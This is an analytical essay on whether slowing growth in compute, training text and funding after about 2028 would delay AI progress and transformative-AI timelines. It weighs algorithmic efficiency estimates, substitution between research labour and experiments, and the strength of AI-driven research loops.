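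But that calculation counts only human researchers. After examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR reported on 5 November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause, and estimated that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted.

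If METR is right, AI assistance accounts for 0.8 of Anthropic's 2x pace of progress, or 40%, and everything else accounts for the other 60%. If only that 60% depended on compute growth, halving the growth would reduce progress by 30%, compared with 50% if all progress depended on it. That assumption is optimistic, since AI assistants also run on chips. Whether they could keep improving methods with less compute for experiments is a separate dispute.

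The evidence for METR's estimate is hard to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question METR's independence because it relies on the company's cooperation. METR noted that progress in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos in spring 2026, Todd also suspected an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* METR had internal data that these critics lacked, so its finding about compute deserves more weight than theirs, but its 80%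 figure is only a rough estimate.

Diminishing returns would lengthen the delay. The flattening at the top of the Llama and Qwen results might mean that each doubling of compute adds less than the one before, even after the correction for data. When Whitfill and colleagues built this into their forecast, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. Models appear to have reached one-week tasks already, so that forecast now looks too slow. If there are diminishing returns, reasoning models and AI assistance have so far more than made up for them.

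A lab can also respond to a slowdown by moving compute from experiments to final training runs. If it raises the final runs' share of research compute from a tenth to a fifth, the paper's values for γ and λ ÷ β imply that the horizon gains about 0.4 doublings, or six or seven weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time. The lab can double the share only a few times before it has no experiments left to cut.

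### The lag between compute and capability

In the main equation, horizon growth responds immediately to compute growth, though Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory needs time to turn new chips into better methods and released models. In a reply to *Slowdown After 2028*, one commenter expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032. In 2029, laboratories would still be learning how to do much larger training runs with the compute they had just acquired. Their existing chips would also support useful experiments for a while before the returns diminished.

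The commenter's low-confidence guess was that if laboratories stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. The equations above give a way to check this. If experimental compute had been growing fourfold a year and then stopped growing, algorithmic progress would halve after

1 ÷ (λ × ln 4) ≈ 0.72 ÷ λ years

If doubling the experiments doubled the rate of progress, λ would be 1 and the rate would halve in about nine months. For the halving to take two or three years, λ would have to be between about 0.24 and 0.36, so that doubling the experiments sped up progress by only 18% to 28%. Such a small gain is plausible if many experiments duplicate one another or have to wait for earlier results. The commenter also expected laboratories to use their staff and compute more efficiently once they stopped expanding, an effect the equations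 leave out.

A lag between slower compute growth and slower capability growth matters more when progress is fast. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to about 1,000 in two years, or six months of work. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach only about 170 hours. Progress would probably weaken gradually over those two years, so 1,000 hours is an upper limit, but models could still pass several milestones before anyone noticed a slowdown. The lag would also delay the recovery. If compute growth picked up again in 2031, laboratories would need time to turn the new chips into better models.

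### Scarce text

Extra compute may also improve models less because developers are running out of text to train on. Pretraining works best when the number of weights and the amount of text grow together. If the amount of text stays fixed, a larger network has more capacity but learns from the same examples, so the gains shrink. The larger Llama 3.1 models may have shown a small version of this effect.

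Processing one token takes about six operations for each weight that the model uses, so

training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

For a fixed ratio of tokens to active weights, the text needed for a run is

tokens ≈ √(training compute × tokens per active weight ÷ 6)

The 2022 Chinchilla study found that about 20 tokens per weight was best. Meta later measured 40 for its largest Llama 3 model. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their weights for each token. This saves compute, but a January 2025 study that Nesov cites found that sparse models need more text for each active weight. A model that uses an eighth of its weights at a time needs about three times as much, and one that uses a thirty-second needs about six times as much.

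| Training run | Weights in use | Tokens per active weight | Text needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, forecast for 2026 | One in 8 | 120 | 280 trillion tokens |
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, forecast for 2026 | One in 32 | 240 | 400 trillion tokens |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, forecast for 2028 | One in 32 | 240 | 1,400 trillion tokens |

The developers of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout reported training on 36 and 40 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023, much of it of poor quality. Developers can also train a model on the same text more than once. A 2023 study found that five passes were almost as good as five times as much new text, and that up to 15 still helped somewhat. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens gives 200 trillion, half of what the sparser 2026 model needs. For the 2028 model, a developer would have to find 100 trillion good tokens and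 make 14 passes over them, which Nesov thought would probably not work very well.

The study of repetition used datasets of less than a trillion tokens. One commenter suspected that repeating much larger datasets would help less, because they already contain many differently worded explanations of the same ideas. Another replied that extra text still contains examples of rare things that a model has not yet learned. Nobody in the discussion had results from datasets of tens of trillions of tokens.

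Developers can also train on images and video, or have models write new text. Epoch AI included other media when it estimated that there would be enough data by 2030 for a training run of at least 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly more than Nesov's 2028 model. Reinforcement learning needs little natural text, because the model generates its own attempts at tasks. Nesov doubted in 2025 that it could replace pretraining. In a study he cited, reinforcement learning made models more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but the original models solved more problems when both were allowed many attempts. The original models overtook the trained ones somewhere between 8 and 400 tries. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that pretraining has already produced, a shortage of text limits it too.

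A commenter suggested that a developer could get around this by collecting the correct solutions a model finds after many attempts, pretraining the next model on them, and repeating the process. That should work best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Horizons have grown since then, which makes a low ceiling on reinforcement learning look less likely, at least for checkable tasks. Text could still become scarce for subjects where answers can't be checked automatically.

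Infobae reported that METR found no evidence at Anthropic of a major obstacle in data, compute or algorithms over the next 12 months, but that METR had changed its mind several times during the review and had little confidence in the conclusion. A shortage of text around 2028 would come after that period and coincide with the slowdown in compute that Nesov projected. Laboratories would then have less new compute each year, and each doubling of compute would improve their models less.

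## Whether better algorithms can replace compute

Suppose a laboratory's compute has been growing fourfold a year and better methods have been tripling what each FLOP achieves every year, so effective compute has been growing twelvefold a year. If compute growth falls to 1.4-fold a year, as on Nesov's plateau, methods would have to improve 8.6-fold a year to keep up the old pace, which is almost twice as fast as before on a logarithmic scale.

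If methods kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would still grow 4.2-fold a year, and a milestone two years away at the old pace would take about three and a half years. If progress in methods slowed in proportion to growth in compute, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume, the milestone would take about eight years.

Some people expect algorithms to keep improving even if compute growth slows, because they think progress is limited mainly by insight. They argue that once someone has worked out how to do something, others can repeat it with a fraction of the compute, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips and enough good researchers should keep advancing. Critics reply that researchers discover and confirm good ideas by running experiments, and that some ideas only pay off in very large runs. In that case, a shortage of compute also slows the discovery of new ideas.

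### How fast methods are improving

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how quickly it reduces the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated a gain of about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, counting only pretraining. Many forecasts still use that estimate.

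Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, produced a higher estimate. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models score close to 100%, so the team combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from more compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation share the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so

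yearly gain in efficiency = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The range is wide, from no gain to 50-fold a year, mainly because *k* is so uncertain. Llama 2 gives a fourfold yearly gain and Llama 3.1 a 20-fold one. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 points a year, and better methods account for about 0.3 of that. Ho and colleagues infer that capability would still rise by 0.3 points a year if training compute stopped growing, assuming laboratories could keep finding better methods at the same rate.

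In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives a much higher estimate of 16- to 60-fold gains a year between 2023 and 2025, including gains from post-training.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Matching a 2012 image classifier, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold |
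| Most capable language models at each date | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Language models with the best methods at each date | 9-fold (3 to 40) |
| Catching up with existing language models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The estimates from Ho and colleagues and MIRI differ so much partly because they are based on different models. Ho and colleagues based their sixfold figure on models that set new records, while MIRI followed the models that used training compute most efficiently, whether or not they were the best of their time. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If MIRI's rate applied to it, a competitor could match it a year later with between 8 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 used.

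Catching up is easier because a follower can copy methods that the leader had to discover. It can also train a small model on the output of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation because part of the compute behind them went into the stronger model. Some of the catch-up gain may also be illusory, because newer models are more likely to have seen benchmark questions in training, and many use more compute for each answer, which training compute doesn't include.

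A frontier laboratory has nobody to copy, so the sixfold figure better indicates what would happen there if compute stopped growing. The catch-up rate matters more for how quickly others could follow. Hernandez and Brown pointed out that measuring progress on existing capabilities can also understate it. Some new capabilities would have taken an astronomical amount of compute with older methods, and measurements that begin once a model has the capability leave out that gain.

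Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that efficiency has been improving several-fold a year, perhaps tenfold or more, but that most of the gain may come from better data rather than new algorithms. Changing some of the statistical assumptions would shift the estimates by close to a factor of ten. If data is the main source, past gains are a weaker guide to the future, because a developer can remove the worst text from its training set only once. It can keep producing new tasks and examples for post-training, but that takes money and often compute.

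### Gains that appear only at large scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* found that pretraining became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and changed one component at a time, such as the way it encodes word order. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance.

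Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch to the Transformer, the improvements made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, but some of the improvements overlap. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and sparse models raises the total to about 76. The gain to be explained is almost 300 times larger.

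Much of the missing gain appeared when the team trained models of different sizes. They compared the Transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a leading design before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the team takes as the typical training compute for a notable model in 2023, gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage.

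The other large gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended increasing model size faster than the amount of training text. The Chinchilla study corrected this in 2022. The correction matters more in larger runs, and by 2023 it was worth another 3.7-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. In logarithmic terms, the two large gains made up 88% of that total, and both depend on the scale of the training run.

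The experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, so the 2023 figures rest on a very long extrapolation. The two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the LSTM and Transformer trends is 25% larger or smaller. But LSTMs might look better if they were tuned as carefully as Transformers have been. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* had concluded the opposite, that changes in how efficiency varies with scale were negligible. It relied on a statistical fit to published models, which grew larger as their methods improved, so the effects of size and methods are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues' controlled comparison is better evidence that such changes occur, though not of their exact size.

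These results mean that part of the measured threefold yearly gain comes from an old invention becoming more valuable as training runs grow. If a developer trains a larger Transformer every year without changing its design, its models become about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but no more efficient than the previous year's Transformer. This part of the gain would stop as soon as runs stopped growing, even if researchers still had plenty of ideas.

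A 76-fold gain over 11 years at a fixed small scale is only about 1.5-fold a year, close to the rate at which chips improve. If methods improved that slowly on Nesov's plateau, a milestone two years away would take almost seven years. This may be too pessimistic for a laboratory whose compute levelled off at a large scale, because it could still use every method that works at that scale.

A shortage of compute could also keep researchers from recognising good ideas. The benefit of an invention like the Transformer looks modest in small tests, and some ideas might even make small models worse. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an Epoch AI article by a University of Chicago team, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and did not simply work at small scale first and then carry over to larger models.

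Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful explanation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Laboratories may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If compute were fixed, they would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. Past data cannot show how much they would find, because the leading laboratories have not yet had to try.

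### What GPT-5 shows

GPT-5 looks like a counterexample, since Epoch AI thinks that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. OpenAI therefore gained in about six months what the frontier usually gains in a year. With the methods unchanged, the same gain would have taken far more compute:

e^((2.65 − 2.09) ÷ 0.168) ≈ 28 times as much

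The answer is 16 using *k* from Llama 2 and over 100 using *k* from Llama 3.1. Either way, OpenAI got a large improvement without a larger final training run.

But GPT-5, unlike GPT-4.5, is a reasoning model. OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, came out before GPT-4.5 and already scored 2.28. Its successor o3 scored 2.51, so GPT-5 improved on OpenAI's best earlier model by only 0.14, about three months of progress at the usual rate. By switching to reasoning models, OpenAI moved part of the computation from training to use. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, at a much higher inference cost.

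GPT-5 shows that a better model does not always need a larger training run. But OpenAI's research spending was rising fast at the time, so GPT-5 is not evidence that a lab can make better models without more compute for research.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The inputs to AI research are labour, from people or from AI, and experimental compute. The elasticity of substitution between them, written σ, measures how easily one can replace the other, based on how much a laboratory changes its mix when relative prices change. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. If σ is 2, a laboratory that minimises its costs uses four times as much compute per researcher. If σ is 0.5, it uses only about 1.4 times as much, because compute is a poor replacement for people.

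The same number determines what happens when labour becomes abundant and compute does not. A standard formula for research effort is

research effort = (γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The weight γ reflects the importance of compute. With equal weights and compute held fixed, more labour has these effects:

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
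|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | None |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | None |

When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and even an unlimited supply of AI researchers can make only limited progress. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more labour always helps.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for AI that can do all the work of a human researcher. Better methods let a laboratory run more copies of that AI on the same chips, and the copies find still better methods. Suppose methods improve in proportion to research effort raised to the power λ, and that improvements get harder to find at a rate β, as in the equations of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. With the number of chips fixed, progress can feed on itself without limit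 only if

- λ is greater than β, when σ is above 1;
- (1 − γ) × λ is greater than β, when σ is exactly 1;
- β is negative, when σ is below 1.

If β were negative, each discovery would make the next one easier, and progress would have accelerated even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so if compute and labour are complements, a laboratory almost certainly needs more chips to keep accelerating.

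The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. It compares each laboratory's compute per employee with the ratio of pay to the rental price of chips. As compute became cheaper relative to people, the laboratories used much more of it per person. This gives a σ of 2.58, which suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

The calculation treats an hour of computing as equally useful in any year, but an experiment that was close to the frontier in 2020 would be very small today. Whitfill and Wu tried a version in which researchers' experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models. Frontier models grew faster than compute became cheaper, so each frontier experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, yet the laboratories did not replace experiments with people. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The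 model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

| Data used | Estimate with raw compute | Estimate with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for chip prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

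The raw-compute result is less secure than it appears. A different method for calculating chip prices lowers the estimate to 0.89, too close to 1 to tell substitutes from complements. Whitfill and Wu also note that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the estimate, but doing so changed it completely.

The frontier-experiments result rests on worse data. Nobody outside the labs knew how much compute the labs had used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a 2024 press report about OpenAI. This assumption fixes in advance the number of frontier experiments, which the calculation needs to measure. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The study explains why the two sides disagree but cannot settle which is right.

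How far better algorithms can replace compute depends a lot on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of the frontier scale predict the results of a full run, a laboratory can do a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. Compute would still limit progress if that ratio stayed constant, because the tests would have to grow with the frontier. AI that kept getting better at predicting large runs from small ones would raise the limit. The Chicago team's finding about past advances suggests that such predictions would be difficult for the inventions that matter most.

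### The case for a software-driven acceleration

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, has argued that compute would probably not prevent a rapid acceleration. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, more than three years of progress would take place in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, which includes the contribution of growing compute, but in their scenario all the progress comes from software. If they are right, better methods would more than replace the missing compute.

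In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought piece he describes as a rough note, Davidson calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to such an acceleration. The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments because they choose more promising ideas, design more informative tests, and learn what they can from small models before trying large ones. A million tireless AI researchers could spend far more thought on each experiment than people do today.

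Calculating a ceiling from today's mix of labour and compute is also risky, because the table above assumes that laboratories now have the two in balance. With σ at 0.5, the same calculation for a laboratory with today's chips and only one slow researcher would imply that no amount of extra labour could more than double its progress. A real laboratory with thousands of staff progresses much more than twice as fast as that one would. Compute has been growing faster than staff, so laboratories may now be short of labour. If they are, AI researchers could speed up progress a great deal before reaching a ceiling.

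This argument makes an early burst of progress more plausible, but it does not remove the ceiling if the inputs are complements. Models that leave out experiments do not remove it either. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI can take over from human researchers, but states that it does not cover shortages of training or experimental compute.

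In a 2025 Epoch AI article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued for better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues describe ways to get it. A laboratory could randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to its teams and compare the results. To save money, it could vary the amount of AI labour instead of moving people around. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, the two are complements.

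### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI's contribution to research was already enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues with different units. In their model, the loop sustains itself if

return to research × research gain per index point × 6.5 > 1

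The return to research compares the growth of efficiency with the growth of research inputs. Both had been roughly tripling every year, so the return is set to 1. The 6.5 comes from the past relationship between training compute and the index, and it means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. If each point made research 15% more productive, those 0.065 points would raise research output by about 1%, enough to produce another 1% gain in efficiency, and so on. The threshold is therefore about 15% per point.

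The actual productivity gain per point was probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Claude would have had to make staff about 12 times as productive to reach the threshold over the same 16 points.

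That margin is less safe than it looks. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that efficiency has been improving sixfold a year. At that rate, with the other numbers unchanged, the threshold drops to about 9%. But research inputs may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold if progress stayed the same. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. The 9% figure is also an average since early 2025, and the recent value is probably higher.

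Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that each of its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than the company's staff 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But lines of code are a weak measure of discovery, and Anthropic is reporting on its own product.

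Ramez Naam is more cautious about the same trends. If the economists he cites are right that much of the recent acceleration came from higher spending and other inputs, the laboratories' recent pace is weak evidence of what they could do without more compute.

A test by METR suggests that AI agents may run out of useful research discoveries sooner than people do. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little progress after a few thousand dollars of computing. People kept finding more, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow problem.

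Uneven progress could also end an acceleration early. If training consisted of two processes that each used half the compute, and AI could improve only one of them, training would become only twice as efficient even if AI eliminated that process's compute use. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are quick to check, such as making code run faster, and least with new network designs, which take much longer to test. Gundlach and colleagues trace most past progress to new network designs.

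Even below the threshold, the loop speeds up progress. At 9% per point, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, then a smaller one, until the total is a little over 2%. This would roughly double the pace of algorithmic progress, which is enough to explain METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, mostly because of AI assistance, even if the loop does not yet sustain itself.

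But the loop multiplies the progress that people and chips produce, so in this model, if staff and compute both grew half as fast, the rate of progress would eventually halve too, including the part that comes from AI. AI assistance could soften the slowdown at first, while laboratories were still benefiting from recent models. To make up for it permanently, the loop would have to cross the threshold and stay above it despite the need for experiments.

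## What the constraints imply for when transformative AI arrives

Nobody knows how capable AI must become before it transforms the economy, so forecasters can't directly convert a delay in when AI can complete month-long tasks into a date for transformative AI. They spread their probability over a range of possible capability thresholds. If AI is moving through that range quickly now and will move through it slowly after 2030, each of the next few years is more likely to be the year transformative AI arrives than any later year.

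### Soon or much later

Nesov wrote in *Slowdown After 2028* that the next comparable advance could take decades if the systems of about 2030 fall short and training on reasoning does not create new abilities. Benjamin Todd makes the argument more fully in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he updated for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours in October 2026. The article is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans.

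Todd attributes AI progress to developers adding more and more compute and researchers. He thinks both can keep growing at their recent pace until at least 2028, but not much beyond 2030. Progress will then slow unless AI revenue can pay for the next systems and AI can do much of the research itself. Todd expects it to become clear between 2028 and 2032 which will happen. If AI that can contribute to AI research has not arrived by then, he thinks the chance of getting it in any given year drops substantially.

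The reasoning behind that drop fits in one line:

chance of arrival in a year ≈ chance per tenfold increase in effective compute × tenfold increases that year

If each tenfold increase in effective compute is about as likely as the next to be enough for transformative AI, the chance that it arrives in a given year rises and falls with the growth rate of effective compute.

An illustrative example shows the size of the effect. The 8% in it is an assumption, not anyone's forecast. Suppose that transformative AI has an 8% chance of arriving in each year from 2027, provided it has not arrived already. Then

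chance by the end of 2030 = 1 − 0.92⁴ ≈ 28%

and if the 8% continues, the total passes 50% in 2035. Now suppose growth drops to Nesov's plateau after 2030. Compute then grows 3.7 times more slowly on a logarithmic scale, and 8% divided by 3.7 is about 2.2%. The median is the point at which

0.92⁴ × 0.978ⁿ = 0.5

which gives *n* ≈ 16 years after 2030, or 2047. The slowdown moves the median by 12 years but leaves the chance by the end of 2030 at 28%.

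Milder slowdowns have a smaller effect. Todd estimates that progress that used to take two years will take three to five if only compute growth slows, and five to seven if growth in the research workforce slows as well. The table applies those ratios to the same 8%.

| What happens after 2030 | Yearly chance | Median |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 8% | 2035 |
| Compute growth slows as Todd expects | 3.2% to 5.3% | 2037 to 2042 |
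| Compute and hiring both slow as Todd expects | 2.3% to 3.2% | 2042 to 2046 |
| Nesov's plateau | 2.2% | 2047 |
| Nesov's plateau, but progress keeps its pace until the end of 2032 | 2.2% from 2033 | 2041 |

The last row allows for the lag between compute and capability. Two more years at the old pace move the median date about six years earlier.

The starting annual probability matters even more. A forecaster who starts at a 20% chance of transformative AI per year has a median of early 2030, before any slowdown, so a compute shortage affects only the later part of the forecast. Starting at 3% gives a median of about 2049, which the same plateau would push to around 2100. People who already expect transformative AI soon can therefore accept all of Nesov's claims about funding and hardly change their median.

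### How well the premises hold

The evidence that compute growth must slow is strongest for chips. AI chips used about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and Todd puts their share of its most advanced capacity at around half in 2026. The two figures may not cover the same production lines, but AI clearly has much less room left to grow by displacing phone chips. If the total computing power of new AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and each chip improves 1.3-fold a year, AI needs about 1.9 times as many wafers each year. At that rate, its wafer use would double in about 13 months and take up all of today's capacity.

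After that, supply depends on new fabs, and new fabs depend on lithography machines, which print the circuits. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that leading-edge fabs need. Todd cites an estimate that ASML's maximum output might let world chip production grow only 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving 30% a year, compute would grow 1.56-fold annually. One of the commenters who challenged Nesov reached the same figure using 30% growth in production and 20% improvement in chips.

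Electricity is another constraint. Todd estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 if sales stay at their current level, and that another tenfold increase by 2030 would raise that to 40% or more.

The funding limit is the part of this premise most likely to be wrong. Todd puts the annualised revenue of frontier AI companies at about $100 billion and says it has grown at a rate of 5.5-fold a year so far in 2026. At that pace it would reach $10 trillion in under three years. Todd thinks AI that earned that much would be close to AGI anyway, so revenue would remove the funding limit mainly in scenarios where transformative AI arrives early.

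The premise that progress follows compute has less support. If METR is right that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster compute growth, the pace of progress can change while compute growth stays the same. But Anthropic's compute was growing about fourfold a year, far faster than the 1.4-fold or 1.56-fold growth of a slowdown.

The yearly chance of AGI can also fall for reasons unrelated to compute. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be an easy problem, with a 20% chance of success each year, or a hard one, with a 2% chance. The yearly chance starts at 11%. After four years without success, the problem is more likely to be the hard one, so the chance falls to 7.5% even if compute has kept growing at full speed. A forecaster who gives lower yearly chances after 2030 therefore may not expect a compute shortage.

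Todd's own estimates imply a much smaller drop in the yearly chance of transformative AI than the illustrative example does. He gives very roughly a 40% chance that it arrives within a few years, 30% that it arrives after that but before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a world that looks fairly normal for decades. If "a few years" means by the end of 2029, the yearly chance is about 15% until then and about 11% from 2030 to 2035. Todd warns that his percentages can move by 25 points from one day to the next.

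### How forecasting models treat money

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was the standard model for years. Cotra estimated how much compute training a transformative model would take, mainly by comparison with the human brain, and then estimated when someone could afford it. That date depended on the price of compute, algorithmic progress, and how much a developer was willing to pay. She assumed that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that this figure would double every two years until it reached about 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. After that, spending would grow only as fast as the economy. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

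One per cent of US GDP is now about $320 billion, which her spending path would reach around 2041. If the system has a four-year working life, as assumed earlier for Abilene, a nine-month run costing that much would need a system worth $1.7 trillion, and a run of three and a half months would need one worth $4.4 trillion.

The largest runs of 2026 probably cost between several hundred million dollars and $2 billion, which is close to Cotra's path, but she underestimated the growth rate. A $2 billion run whose cost grows 3.5-fold a year, the current rate on Epoch AI's dashboard, would reach 1% of GDP in about 2030. In Cotra's model, rising budgets help for another 15 years, with no sharp break. On present trends, spending would reach the same ceiling a decade earlier, which is why the argument that transformative AI will arrive either early or much later has become more pressing since 2020.

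Cotra now works at METR and has much shorter timelines. In November 2026, according to Mother Jones, she said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", but she also wanted far more and better evidence.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a model without an explicit budget limit of this kind. The model converts a projected path for compute and research staff into effective compute, and estimates how much effective compute each milestone needs. Todd reports that compute growth slows gradually along this path. The AI Futures Project told a reader that slower future growth in compute and labour is one reason the late end of its forecasts extends so far.

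The model uses revenue as a gauge of capability. In the project's data, the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the index has been rising about 15 points a year. If slower data-centre growth cut the index's rise to 10 points a year and the same relationship held, revenue would grow about 4.6-fold a year instead of tenfold.

The group's preferred gauge in August was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. It wanted to date the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put the current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. He assumed that the gain above 1 doubles every five months:

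log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives a date of about May 2028. Estimates based on revenue and on time horizons were close to it. Nesov did not expect spending to level off until after 2028, so the central date depends very little on later funding.

The slowdown shows up in the later years of the forecasts. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, gave a 60% chance that the automated coder would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Those figures imply a yearly chance of about 24% up to 2030 and 13% afterwards, although part of the fall reflects his allowance for errors in the model. The model's compute data dated from December 2025, before the autumn's credit squeeze and Anthropic's share offering. Halstead said he had become more optimistic about AI capex since that December.

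### The latest dates

METR's report on Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change their forecasts within days. On 10 November, they wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

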